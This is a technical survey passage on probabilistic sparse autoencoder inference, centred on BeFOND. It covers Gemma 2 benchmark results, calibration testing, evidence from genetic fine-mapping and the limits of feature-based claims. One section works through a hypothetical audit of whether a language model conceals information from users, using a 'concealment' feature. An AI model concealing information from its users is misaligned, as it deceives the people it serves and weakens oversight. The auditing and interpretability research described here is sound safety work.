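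Columns learned at equal speed may not be equally accurate, because when a rare feature occurs once in a batch, BeFOND moves its column quickly towards a single noisy example. In practice, the benefit of speed seems to outweigh this drawback. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with known features, BeFOND detected rare features better after 1,000 updates than two versions with ordinary gradients did after 100,000, though each version had its own settings.

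### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on 50 million activation vectors from layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained three other models on the same data:

- BatchTopK SAEs.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the input by itself.
- A mean-field model, which infers a code for each input in 20 rounds and learns its dictionary with Adam.

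They also scored Gemma Scope, Google's released JumpReLU SAEs for the same layer.

One benchmark, sparse probing, trains a classifier on one or five selected features and averages its accuracy over 113 tasks. The other, RAVEL, edits features to change one fact the language model associates with an entity, such as a city's country, and checks that other facts, such as the city's language, stay the same. The RAVEL score averages success at both. The Gemma Scope rows use the best-scoring Gemma Scope sparsity level at each size.

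| Method | One-feature accuracy, 16,000 features | One-feature accuracy, 524,000 features | RAVEL, 16,000 features | RAVEL, 524,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 77.1% | 78.9% | 0.786 | 0.827 |
| BatchTopK | 76.7% | 77.3% | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 76.8% | 77.4% | 0.731 | 0.743 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 76.1% | 75.1% | 0.696 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope | 77.3% | 77.4% | 0.749 | 0.756 |

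The RAVEL result is stronger, because BeFOND led at every dictionary size by margins many times larger than the variation between seeds. At the largest size it was better than BatchTopK both at changing the intended fact (0.800 against 0.719) and at preserving the others (0.854 against 0.776). Bricken and colleagues worried that better inference might recover features that the language model doesn't use. Editing BeFOND's features changed the model's answers more selectively, so the model evidently does use the directions they describe.

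BeFOND's probing advantage is small, and Gemma Scope was slightly ahead at 16,000 and 65,000 features. At the largest size, BeFOND's lead over BatchTopK shrinks from 1.6 percentage points to 0.3 when the probe uses five features instead of one. BeFOND seems to concentrate a concept in one feature more often, without capturing much more information overall.

Vafaii and colleagues also report that BeFOND with 524,000 features matched the one-feature accuracy of a Gemma Scope SAE of the same size after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. This comparison overstates the reduction in data because it omits the 500 million tokens they used to work out how to whiten the activation vectors (rescale them to have equal variance in every direction) before training. BatchTopK and Matryoshka, trained on 50 million whitened vectors, also roughly matched Gemma Scope,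 so much of the thousandfold reduction in training data isn't specific to BeFOND.

These gains have a price, since training BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK.

### What BeFOND's probabilities leave out

BeFOND can't represent a feature that is clearly present but weak, so its activation probability mixes up whether a feature is present with how close it is to its usual strength. Suppose a column is ten times as long as the noise's standard deviation, the prior activity is 1%, and $x$ lies halfway along the column. The score then equals the hurdle, and the activation probability stays at 1%, even though $x$ is five noise standard deviations from zero and no other feature could account for it. A spike-and-slab model whose slab has a standard deviation equal to the column's length would give 99.6%.

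Treating features as independent causes the false confidence described earlier, and fixing their strengths makes it worse. In the example with two overlapping features and $x$ halfway between them, if both strengths are fixed at 1, the exact posterior gives each feature a 50% probability of being active. The two are almost never active together, because that would overshoot $x$. The best independent approximation gives one feature a probability of 99.9% and the other 0.01%. Vafaii and colleagues plan to add interactions between pairs of features, which would let the model represent two features as alternatives.

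BeFOND uses a KL weight of $\beta = 1.5$ for the largest Gemma dictionary, which gives the evidence two thirds of its proper weight. If a feature has a 1% prior probability of being active and the evidence adds 6 to the log-odds, the correct activation probability is 80%, but the weighted version gives 36%.

The moving prior has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Like the iterative Poisson model described earlier, BeFOND counts the same evidence again at every step. For a feature that overlaps no others, it counts the evidence 6.7 times over ten steps with $\beta = 1.5$. If the evidence adds only 2 to the log-odds, the correct probability is 7%, but BeFOND gives 99.98%. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that repeating one observation adds no new measurement, and that the result isn't ordinary Bayesian updating.

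The probabilities therefore also depend on when inference stops. On Gemma, probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while RAVEL scores generally improved with more steps. You can choose the number of steps that suits a task, but the probability that a feature is active shouldn't depend on the task.

The benchmarks made little use of the probabilities. Before scoring, Vafaii and colleagues set every value of 0.5 or less to zero, so a feature with a 45% probability of being active counted the same as one at 0.01%. This discards the uncertain cases, where a probability would add the most information beyond whether a feature is on or off. They applied the same cutoff to the mean-field model, and its one-feature accuracy equalled its AUC, a measure of how well scores rank positive examples above negative ones, at every dictionary size. If the tasks have about as many positive as negative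 examples, this suggests that the probabilities above the cutoff were nearly all alike, probably close to 100%.

None of the three projects checked whether features given a 70% probability of being active were active about 70% of the time. The closest check was BeFOND's rain and sprinkler example, which compared approximate and exact probabilities for two features.

### What made the difference

How the models treat absent features explains much of why VAEase and BeFOND worked and Baker and Li's sampled TopK model didn't. In their model, an absent feature still received noise, which could push it into the active set. VAEase uses a gate to block that noise. BeFOND doesn't sample randomly, so a feature with a probability near zero contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction or the dictionary update.

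Treating features probabilistically isn't enough to succeed on real activations. Like BeFOND, the mean-field model infers activation probabilities separately for each input, but it did worse than BatchTopK on every Gemma measure at every dictionary size. BeFOND differs from the mean-field model in several ways, including the learning rule and the moving prior, and the Gemma experiments don't test these differences separately. The theorem on rare features and the tests on artificial data make the learning rule a plausible reason for BeFOND's lead. If that's right, BeFOND's success is mainly evidence for a better way to learn dictionaries, and its probabilities may be incidental.

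BeFOND can already run with a fixed prior and $\beta = 1$, which would stop it from counting the evidence repeatedly. Running a trained Gemma dictionary with and without these settings would show how much of the RAVEL advantage remains when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule more closely. The dictionary might need retraining, since its columns were fitted to codes that the moving prior had made overconfident.

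## Testing whether activation probabilities are calibrated

To check calibration, you need many inputs whose active sets are known, and for now that means artificial data.

### The procedure

1. Generate activation vectors from known features, recording which features are active in each.
2. Train the model on some of the vectors and compute activation probabilities for the rest.
3. Match each learned column to a true feature.
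4. Sort every pair of a feature and an input into bins by stated probability, for instance 60% to 80%.
5. In each bin, compare the average stated probability with the fraction of pairs in which the true feature was active.
6. Score all the probabilities with the Brier score and the log score.

Matching dictionary columns to true features can go wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) matches each column to the true feature with the highest cosine similarity. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also matches columns to the features whose activity correlates best with theirs. The two methods can disagree when a column mixes several features, and then it isn't clear what the probability refers to. Matching can also mislead when the dictionary holds two copies of a feature. A correct posterior may give each copy a 50% chance of being active when the feature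 is certainly present, so matching both copies to that feature makes the probabilities look far too low.

It therefore helps to run the test twice, once with the true dictionary, which needs no matching, and once with the learned one. If the probabilities are calibrated only with the true dictionary, the learned dictionary is causing the miscalibration.

For a stated probability $q$, the Brier score is $(1-q)^2$ if the feature is active and $q^2$ if it isn't, averaged over all pairs. Lower is better. If the feature is really active with frequency $p$, the expected score is

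$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is zero only when $q = p$, so a model can't improve its score by making its probabilities too extreme. The second term is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so the score is also better when a model separates active features from inactive ones.

For a stated probability $q$, the log score is $-\log q$ if the feature is active and $-\log(1-q)$ if it isn't. Like the Brier score, it is lowest on average when $q$ equals the true frequency, but it penalises confident mistakes much more. If a feature is active, stating 0.01% adds 9.2 to the total log score and 1.0 to the total Brier score, and stating zero makes the log score infinite.

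### Why a tiny average error can mislead

Suppose a model states probabilities for 10,000 features on 1,000 tokens. That makes 10 million pairs, and about 30 features are active per token.

| Stated probability | Pairs | Average stated | Actually active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 9,950,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 1–20% | 20,000 | 8% | 10% |
| 20–80% | 10,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 80–99% | 5,000 | 90% | 60% |
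| Above 99% | 15,000 | 99.8% | 90% |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gap between the last two columns over all pairs. It is only 0.11 percentage points here because 99.5% of the pairs are in the first row, where both numbers are close to zero. Among the 50,000 pairs with a stated probability of at least 1%, the average gap is 12.7 points, and features with a stated probability of about 50% are active only 20% of the time.

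The Brier score needs a baseline for the same reason. If every pair in a row has that row's average stated probability, the model's score is 0.0017. Giving every pair the overall rate of 0.3% scores 0.0030, so the model's score is 43% lower. This baseline has an expected calibration error of zero, although it is useless for telling which features are active.

Other measures, such as accuracy, also look misleadingly good when features are rarely active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised classifier for each of 4,096 artificial features. The classifiers averaged 99.98% accuracy but missed 3.2% of feature activations.

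Errors in the middle of the range also occur in practice. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) estimates which variables in a network influence which others, and gives each possible link a probability. In simulations, links given probabilities of 20% to 40% averaged 28%, but only 6.7% were real, though this group held only a few dozen links. Links given over 80% averaged 99%, and 93.6% were real. The paper describes calibration at the extremes as good, but false links in this top group were about six times as common as the probabilities implied.

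Pooling features can also hide errors. Suppose a model assigns a 50% activation probability to a common feature 800 times and to a rare one 200 times. If the common feature is active in 480 of its 800 cases and the rare one in 20 of its 200, the pooled frequency is 50%, although the separate frequencies are 60% and 10%. Rare features therefore need separate bins from common ones. A feature active on 4 tokens in a million is active only 300 times in 75 million tokens, so in practice you would group features of similar rarity.

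Each bin also needs an error margin. An observed frequency of 70% has a 95% margin of about 16 percentage points with 30 cases and 5 with 300. These figures assume independent cases, but predictions for competing features on the same token tend to be right or wrong together. Resampling whole tokens accounts for this and gives more accurate margins.

### Simulation-based calibration

Any probabilistic model can generate its own test data. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned this into a general check on inference. For sparse coding, it works as follows:

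1. Draw a code from the prior, and use the dictionary and noise model to generate an activation vector from it.
2. Run the inference method on that vector and draw, say, 99 codes from the posterior it computes.
3. Choose a quantity, such as one feature's strength, and count how many of the 99 draws fall below the true value. This count is the true value's rank.
4. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

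If the inference is exact, the true code and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution given the vector. The true value is then equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 99, and the histogram is flat apart from random variation. A U shape means the computed posteriors are too narrow on average, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A slope means they are biased up or down. Spikes at both ends can also occur when successive draws are too similar, a common problem with Gibbs sampling.

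Ranks work poorly for an on/off switch because most of the values are tied, but you can bin the activation probabilities instead. Exact inference gives a feature's true probability of being active under the model, so the feature should be active on about 70% of the simulated inputs where it is assigned a 70% probability. Any persistent gap beyond random variation must come from the inference or a bug.

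Simulation can also check quantities that involve several features. For the vector halfway between two features, the exact posterior gives a 94% probability that exactly one is active. An approximation that gives each feature its correct 52.6% probability of being active, but treats the two as independent, gives 50% instead. A test of the number of active features would detect this error, which separate tests of each feature would miss.

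Talts and colleagues stress that their method checks only the computation. A sampler can therefore pass even if its prior doesn't resemble any language model. To test the effect of a wrong model, you can generate data from a model different from the one being fitted, as *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) does to compare how well several models perform.

### SynthSAEBench

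SynthSAEBench provides artificial data in which the active features are known independently of the model being tested. Each activation vector has 768 numbers and combines an average of 34 active features from a true dictionary of 16,384. The most common feature is active in 40% of vectors and the rarest in 0.05%. An active feature typically has a strength between 4 and 5.

The features also depend on one another. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", cannot be active at the same time. Weaker correlations link features across the whole dictionary.

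Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features, because they expect SAEs trained on real models to have fewer features than the true number too. They treated each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best and scored it with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true activations it finds. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while the supervised classifiers reached 0.974. F1 evaluates on/off decisions, so these scores don't measure whether activation probabilities are calibrated.

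The benchmark assumes that every feature is a linear direction, which may not be true in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or their overlap, and that real networks may behave in ways no one has thought to simulate.

For a calibration test, the benchmark's most important omission is noise, since each vector is exactly the sum of its features and a constant. The compressed-sensing rule quoted earlier requires about 210 dimensions here, times an unknown constant, and the benchmark has 768. With the true dictionary, exact inference could probably identify nearly every active set, so nearly all its probabilities would be close to 0 or 1 and the middle bins would be almost empty. A calibration test on this benchmark should therefore add noise of a known size.

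The features also overlap only mildly. The cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, so pairs with a similarity of 0.8, as in the earlier examples, should be very rare. Because the benchmark draws every vector separately, it can't test priors that use the surrounding text.

Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks included a "perfect oracle" that returns the true strengths of the first 4,096 features, to check that the benchmarks score correct answers highly. A calibration test could use a similar control. With 20 features and added noise, you can compute the exact posterior by scoring every possible set of active features, and any test that marks that posterior as miscalibrated has a mistake.

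### Evidence from genetics

Geneticists have tested spike-and-slab probabilities on a closely related problem called fine-mapping, which is finding which genetic variants affect a trait such as cholesterol level. The trait measured in many people corresponds to the activation vector, each variant to a dictionary column, and each variant's effect to a feature strength. Many columns are almost identical because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. The columns are measured rather than learned, so fine-mapping is comparable to inference with a known dictionary.

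*Bayesian variable selection regression for genome-wide association studies and other large-scale problems* (Guan and Stephens, 2011) tested calibration on fifty simulated datasets by sorting genetic variants into bins by their stated probability of affecting the trait, then counting how many in each bin did. The probabilities were well calibrated when the method estimated the prior activity and the slab's width from the data, but could be badly calibrated when the researchers fixed these settings at wrong values. The wrong values barely changed how many true variants the method found at each error rate, because a wrong prior can shift all the probabilities without much changing their order. Benchmarks that only rank features could miss miscalibration for the same reason.

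FINEMAP searches for the most probable active sets instead of scoring all of them. From its current set, it considers every neighbour that adds, removes or swaps one variant, then moves to one at random with chances proportional to their posterior probabilities. It keeps a record of every set it has scored. Benner, Spencer and colleagues (2016) compared FINEMAP with exhaustive search on 150 variants, allowing up to four to be active. The largest difference in any variant's probability was 0.06 percentage points in the typical dataset and about 10 points in the worst. FINEMAP slightly overstated the highest probabilities and understated lower ones because it leaves out many improbable sets. This comparison shows that the search approximates the model's posterior well, but it doesn't test whether the posterior probabilities are calibrated.

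The software package varbvs (Carbonetto, Zhou and Stephens, 2017) uses variational inference to handle hundreds of thousands of variables. *A Variational Algorithm for Bayesian Variable Selection* (2016) warns that Carbonetto and Stephens's method, which updates variables one at a time, tends to accumulate errors when predictors are correlated. This fits the large errors that Li and colleagues measured for mean-field inference under strong correlation. It's a reason to distrust activation probabilities from these methods when features overlap, though it isn't a calibration test of varbvs.

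### Saying "one of these"

*A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) considers four variables. Variables 1 and 2 are identical, as are 3 and 4, and one variable from each pair affects the outcome. Even unlimited data can't show which one, so the combinations {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4} each have a posterior probability of 25%. Every variable then has an inclusion probability of 50%. Those four inclusion probabilities are correct, but you can't infer from them that each pair certainly contains an active variable.

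A 95% **credible set** is a group of variables with at least a 95% probability of containing one or more active ones. In this example, {1, 2} and {3, 4} are both credible sets. For the activation vector halfway between two features, the set of both features has a 99.6% probability of containing an active one, although neither feature alone has a probability above 52.6%.

Wang and colleagues' method, SuSiE, finds credible sets by writing the code as a sum of $L$ single effects, each with exactly one nonzero entry. It fits one effect at a time to whatever the others leave unexplained:

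1. Calculate how well each variable alone explains the remainder, and turn the results into probabilities that sum to 100%.
2. Subtract the effect's average contribution and move to the next effect.
3. Cycle through the effects until the answer settles.
4. For each effect, list the variables from most to least probable until the total reaches 95%.

The approximation treats the $L$ effects as independent, but within each effect, a higher probability for one variable means lower probabilities for the others. It can therefore represent near-duplicates as alternatives, which a mean-field posterior can't do.

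Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues tested credible sets on 600 simulated traits in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the "Sum of Single Effects" model* (2022). They used real genotypes from regions of about 1,000 variants. On average, 14 variants in each region had a correlation above 0.99 with another variant. One to three variants affected each trait.

With accurate correlations between variants, close to 95% of the sets from SuSiE, FINEMAP and a third method, DAP-G, contained a variant that affected the trait. This figure excludes sets with weakly correlated variants, which the researchers had discarded. Although its sets had good coverage, DAP-G gave some variants with no effect a very high probability of having one.

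SuSiE can still converge to a bad solution. In one example, the opposite effects of two variants partly cancelled out, and SuSiE returned three sets, two of which contained no variant with an effect. To fix this, Zou and colleagues remove each set's variants in turn, refit, restore them and refit again, keeping the result if the ELBO improves. This recovered both true variants.

Credible sets look well suited to SAE features that split one concept into several similar directions. But the fine-mapping tests had at most three active variants, while an SAE may have 64 active features per token, which gives the single effects more ways to interfere with each other.

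### How a wrong model breaks calibration

Geneticists often lack the original genotypes, so they estimate the correlations between variants from other people. When Zou and colleagues used 500 or 1,000 other people from the same population, coverage fell below 95% for all three methods, and it fell further with the smaller group. SuSiE and FINEMAP appeared to add false effects because of errors in the estimated correlations, since setting the number of effects to its true value improved their results. In a separate example, swapping the labels of the two versions of a variant with no effect gave it a probability of 1.00 of having one. A learned dictionary carries a similar risk, because errors in its columns produce errors in their overlaps.

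Assuming the wrong noise variance can change an activation probability substantially. For a feature that overlaps no others, with a prior activity of 10%, a slab variance of 1, a true noise variance of 0.05 and a score of 0.6, the Gibbs formula gives an activation probability of 43%. Assuming half the true noise variance raises this to 95%, and assuming double lowers it to 15%.

A dictionary feature can get a high probability while inactive if the vector comes from a similar feature that the dictionary lacks. With the same settings, if the missing feature has strength 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the inactive one, the inactive feature scores 1.0 and gets a probability of 99.7%. The rest of the vector is almost eight noise standard deviations long, a clear sign that something is missing. But it fits equally badly whether the dictionary feature is on or off, so it cancels out of the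 calculation. Detecting the problem therefore requires a separate check on the size of the leftover error.

Missing information also causes miscalibration in genetics. *FINEMAP-miss* simulated studies that pool several datasets with incomplete information, and the original FINEMAP was severely miscalibrated on them. In most probability bins, far fewer variants affected the trait than the probabilities implied. Filling in the missing statistics greatly improved the results in the smaller of two simulated studies.

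An ordinary calibration plot can miss errors that come from treating features as independent. Suppose feature B can be active only when feature A is, and their directions don't overlap. A is active on 10% of inputs, and B on a quarter of those, so B's overall rate is 2.5%. Now take inputs where the evidence multiplies B's odds by 20. A model that treats the features as independent gives B a probability of 34%, which is correct on average over all such inputs. But B's true probability is 87% when A is clearly active and zero when A is clearly absent. To see the error, you would have to bin the inputs by whether A is active.

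**An approximation that treats features as independent** fails even if the model is right, as the earlier two-feature example showed. Errors about combinations can be larger than errors about single features. At a correlation of 0.99, Li and colleagues' mixtures placed about 65% of the probability on the wrong combinations of correlated predictors, compared with roughly 74% for mean-field.

Several errors can act at once. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) simulated the time until an event, such as the onset of a disease, and some of its simulations were based on UK Biobank genotypes. In those, 84% of the variants to which the paper's method for such data gave a probability of at least 95% mattered. For the other methods, the figure was at most 35%, far below the stated probability. The methods differ in more than their models, so the gap between them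 can't be attributed to one cause.

### What a KL weight does to the probabilities

Many variational models multiply the KL penalty by a weight $\beta$, often to control sparsity. For a fixed dictionary, inference then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Writing out the KL divergence and taking $\beta$ outside gives

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log q(z) - \log p(z) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(x \mid z)\Big]$$

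Now define a modified posterior, with $C$ chosen so that its probabilities sum to one:

$$p_\beta(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)^{1/\beta}}{C}$$

Substituting it in turns the objective into

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_\beta\big) - \beta \log C$$

Since $C$ doesn't depend on $q$, inference fits $q$ to the modified posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power $1/\beta$. Each input therefore counts as $1/\beta$ observations, so a weight of 2 makes it count as half an observation.

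With Gaussian noise, the modified likelihood is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{2\beta\sigma^2}\Big)$$

This gives the same result as assuming a noise variance of $\beta\sigma^2$, so the figures for a wrong noise level also apply here. With exact inference, $\beta = 2$ changes the correct 43% to 15%, and $\beta = 1/2$ changes it to 95%.

A KL weight other than 1 isn't always a mistake. If a training loss adds $\beta$ times the KL penalty to the squared error, with no separate noise variance, the implied noise variance is $\beta/2$. The probabilities are right if this matches the real noise and the model is otherwise correct. A weight above 1 can also compensate for a stated noise variance that is too low.

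You could therefore choose $\beta$ to give the best log score on artificial data with known active sets. But adjusting $\beta$ can't fix missing features or wrong overlaps, and a value chosen on artificial data may not suit a real model. If you instead choose $\beta$ to make codes sparse or reconstructions accurate, there is no particular reason to expect calibrated probabilities.

### No direct test on language-model features

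As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether activation probabilities for SAE features, or for other language model features, are calibrated. The closest-sounding work, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), removes SAE features one at a time and checks how this changes the calibration of the language model's answers, meaning whether its confidence matches how often it answers correctly.

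Standard SAE benchmarks can't show whether activation probabilities are calibrated, and some are poor measures even of general quality. Chanin found that two scores could fall as SAEs trained for longer. Baker and Li's variational SAE had mixed results on the same two scores, so those results are little evidence for or against it.

In their genetic simulations, Zou and colleagues kept real genotypes, with all their correlations, and simulated only the traits, which is more realistic than using fully artificial data. An interpretability researcher could keep a dictionary learned from a real language model, take active sets from its codes for real text, and build new activation vectors from them. Adding reconstruction errors from other tokens would supply realistic noise. The active sets would then be known, and the dictionary's columns would overlap as they do in practice. However, the borrowed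 errors may contain weak traces of features in the dictionary, in which case a few features recorded as inactive would be present.

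## Using activation probabilities in claims about a model

An auditor might want to know whether a language model hides information from its users. Suppose a feature labelled "concealment" appears in the SAE's output, and the auditor reports that the model was concealing something when it answered. This conclusion requires that the feature was active, that it represents concealment, and that it affected the answer. If the auditor reports no concealment, the claim is instead that the concept was absent. An activation probability measures uncertainty about whether the feature was active. It bears only indirectly on the other claims, and most of the errors researchers found in SAE claims in 2026 involve them.

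### "This feature is active here"

An activation probability answers this claim directly, but it leaves out any doubt about the dictionary, prior and noise level.

On/off rules can be unreliable even here. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on one text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. Features they call rare, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active on 64.5% of paraphrases at $k = 32$ but only 49.7% at $k = 128$. Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so choosing $k$ for good reconstruction would have made these features less reliable.

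Many features score close to the cutoff, so a small change in score can change which ones are active. In one case, a feature ranked last among the 128 active features, with a score only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content, it ranked 155th and was no longer active. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

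A posterior over active sets could plausibly have caught many of these errors. Rewording the text might lower a borderline feature's probability from 55% to 45%, while TopK would switch the feature from active to inactive. But a paraphrase can also change the activation vector enough to move the exact posterior from near 100% to near zero, and a feature that responds to particular wording should drop out when that wording changes. Nobody has compared the posterior with TopK in this way. Probabilities would also have to be a better warning sign than a feature's distance from the cutoff, which TopK SAEs already provide. In the main setting, 73% of the time, a feature that dropped out was closer to the cutoff than one that survived. At six other layers, the figure was 75% to 85%.

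Huang and colleagues made features more likely to survive paraphrasing without using probabilities. They trained the SAE to keep a text's active features ranked above competing features on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5% and barely changed reconstruction, but it didn't help on Gemma 2 9B. All these rates come from vectors averaged over a whole text, so they may differ for single tokens.

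### An audit of 1,000 ambiguous tokens

Suppose the concealment feature overlaps with a harmless feature for secrets in fiction. In 20 conversations, the auditor finds 50 tokens each where the activation vector fits both features equally well. For every one of these 1,000 tokens, the posterior is:

| Active set | Probability | Expected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment only | 49% | 490 |
| Fiction only | 49% | 490 |
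| Both | 1% | 10 |
| Neither | 1% | 10 |

Each feature has an activation probability of 50%.

**A hard threshold** flags either all 1,000 tokens or none. With a cutoff of 50%, a tiny error can decide which, by moving every probability to 51% or to 49%. The 10% cutoff suggested earlier for cases where a miss would be serious also flags all 1,000, which is sensible for deciding what to investigate but gives little information about how often the concealment feature was active.

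**An expected count** adds up the probabilities and gives 500. This is correct however the tokens are related, but the error bar isn't. For $n$ tokens with the same activation probability $q$, the variance of the count is

$$n\,q(1-q)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two tokens: how strongly the feature's being on for one token goes with its being on for another, given the activation vectors.

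| How the tokens are related | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 469 to 531 |
| Average correlation of 0.01 | 52 | 397 to 603 |
| Same active set throughout each conversation | 112 | 300 to 700 |
| Same active set on all 1,000 tokens | 500 | 0 or 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 more than triples the error bar. Dependence matters even more if the auditor asks whether the concealment feature was *ever* active. The probability that it was is close to 100% if the tokens are independent, but still 50% if they all share one active set.

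The auditor can't get these correlations from a posterior computed one token at a time. Resampling whole conversations doesn't help either, because every token has the same stated probability and each resampled total is 500. The auditor needs a model that links tokens, for instance through a prior that makes a feature more likely to be active if it was active on the previous token. The auditor can then draw codes for all the tokens together, count the concealment tokens in each draw, and report how much the counts vary.

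Linking tokens might resolve the ambiguity. Suppose each vector multiplies the odds of concealment by 1.1. Starting from even odds, one token gives a probability of 52%. If the same feature was active throughout a conversation and the noise was independent, 50 tokens would multiply the odds by 117, giving 99%. But a small error in a dictionary column would accumulate in the same way.

A joint statement can describe how the two features' activities are related, which separate probabilities omit: "On 98% of these tokens, exactly one of the two features was active, and the activation vectors don't show which." It also helps the auditor choose a next step. More inference on the same vectors is unlikely to help, but reading the conversations might show whether they contain fiction.

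All these figures depend on the two features being equally common. If the prior odds of concealment were a ninth as large, its probability on each token would fall to 10% and the expected count to 100. The error bars in the table don't account for error in the prior.

### "This feature stands for this concept"

To get from a feature to a concept, you need to know how reliable the label is. If the activation vector gives no further information about the concept once you know whether the feature is on, then

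$$p(\text{concept} \mid x) = q\,p(\text{concept} \mid \text{on}) + (1-q)\,p(\text{concept} \mid \text{off})$$

Suppose the concept is present in 60% of cases where the feature is on and 2% of cases where it is off. An activation probability of 70% then gives the concept a probability of 43%. The 60% and 2% figures have to come from labelled text, because the activation probability supplies only $q$.

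Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, showed that feature labels can be badly wrong. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text, a common way to find "reasoning features". For each feature, they then took a few words that strongly activated it and inserted them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly more active, though some of these effects were small.

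Gemini 3 Pro was used to test 248 of the remaining features. For each one, it proposed a description of what the feature detected, wrote text containing no reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning text in ways meant to keep it inactive. None of the 248 passed. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

This is a severe test because the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. A feature that was right 95% of the time on natural text could still fail it. The result shows that the labels weren't robust, but not how often they would mislead someone in practice. It also doesn't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features.

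A posterior over active sets wouldn't have revealed these errors. When someone inserts "Let's break down", the feature is active, so a correct posterior would give it a high probability of being active, which could make the wrong label more persuasive.

Ma and colleagues also give a simplified theory of why sparse codes favour such cues. Suppose reasoning text adds a fixed cue of length 1 to the activation vector, plus a second part of about the same length spread randomly over 100 perpendicular directions. Even with the right dictionary, an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps 56% of the cue's squared length and, by their theorem, at most 1.4% of the second part's. A posterior might keep more of the second part by giving many features a low probability of being active, but a search for the single best reasoning feature would probably still find the cue.

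### "This feature affects the output"

Researchers often choose a feature because its activity correlates with some behaviour, then try to change that behaviour by using the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example where this goes wrong. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

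Guo and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Without further assumptions about the model, observations can't show what would happen if someone moved the activations in a direction in which they never varied in the data. For example, two numbers inside a model might always be equal in the data, while an output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first number gives a slope of 1, but changing the first number alone has no effect on the output.

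The same limit applies to activation probabilities, however well calibrated, because they too come from observed activation vectors. They can help a researcher decide what to remove. If a feature has a 50% probability of being active and a strength of 2 when it is, removing it should subtract $2d_i$ if it is active and nothing if it isn't. But once the researcher has chosen what to subtract, the effect depends on the language model, not on whether the feature was really active.

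Anyone with access to the model's weights can better predict the effect of removing a feature by using gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as the activations change, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. Across four language models, when removing a feature had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for regressions on the feature's activity at the last token. The regressions did worse than chance partly because they predicted no change for features that were inactive at the last token, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. The gradients' predictions were usually poor when Guo and colleagues increased features to five times their highest observed strength.

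Features can change a model's preferences without fixing its mistakes. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict when Gemma 3 models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They screened out features tied to the prompt's format or topic, then changed the remaining ones at the question and the answer options. Of 41,280 such interventions, 35 turned a wrong answer into the right one and 36 turned a right answer into a wrong one. The chosen features still corrected wrong answers about three times as often as random features (0.19% versus 0.06%).

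Nourbakhsh and colleagues also report that 95.5% of the features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting false answers, failed the same screen. This result is less bad than it sounds, because a feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures, and 59% of all features would fail if the measures were unrelated. A posterior wouldn't have revealed these problems, because a feature can be definitely active and still track the answer's letter.

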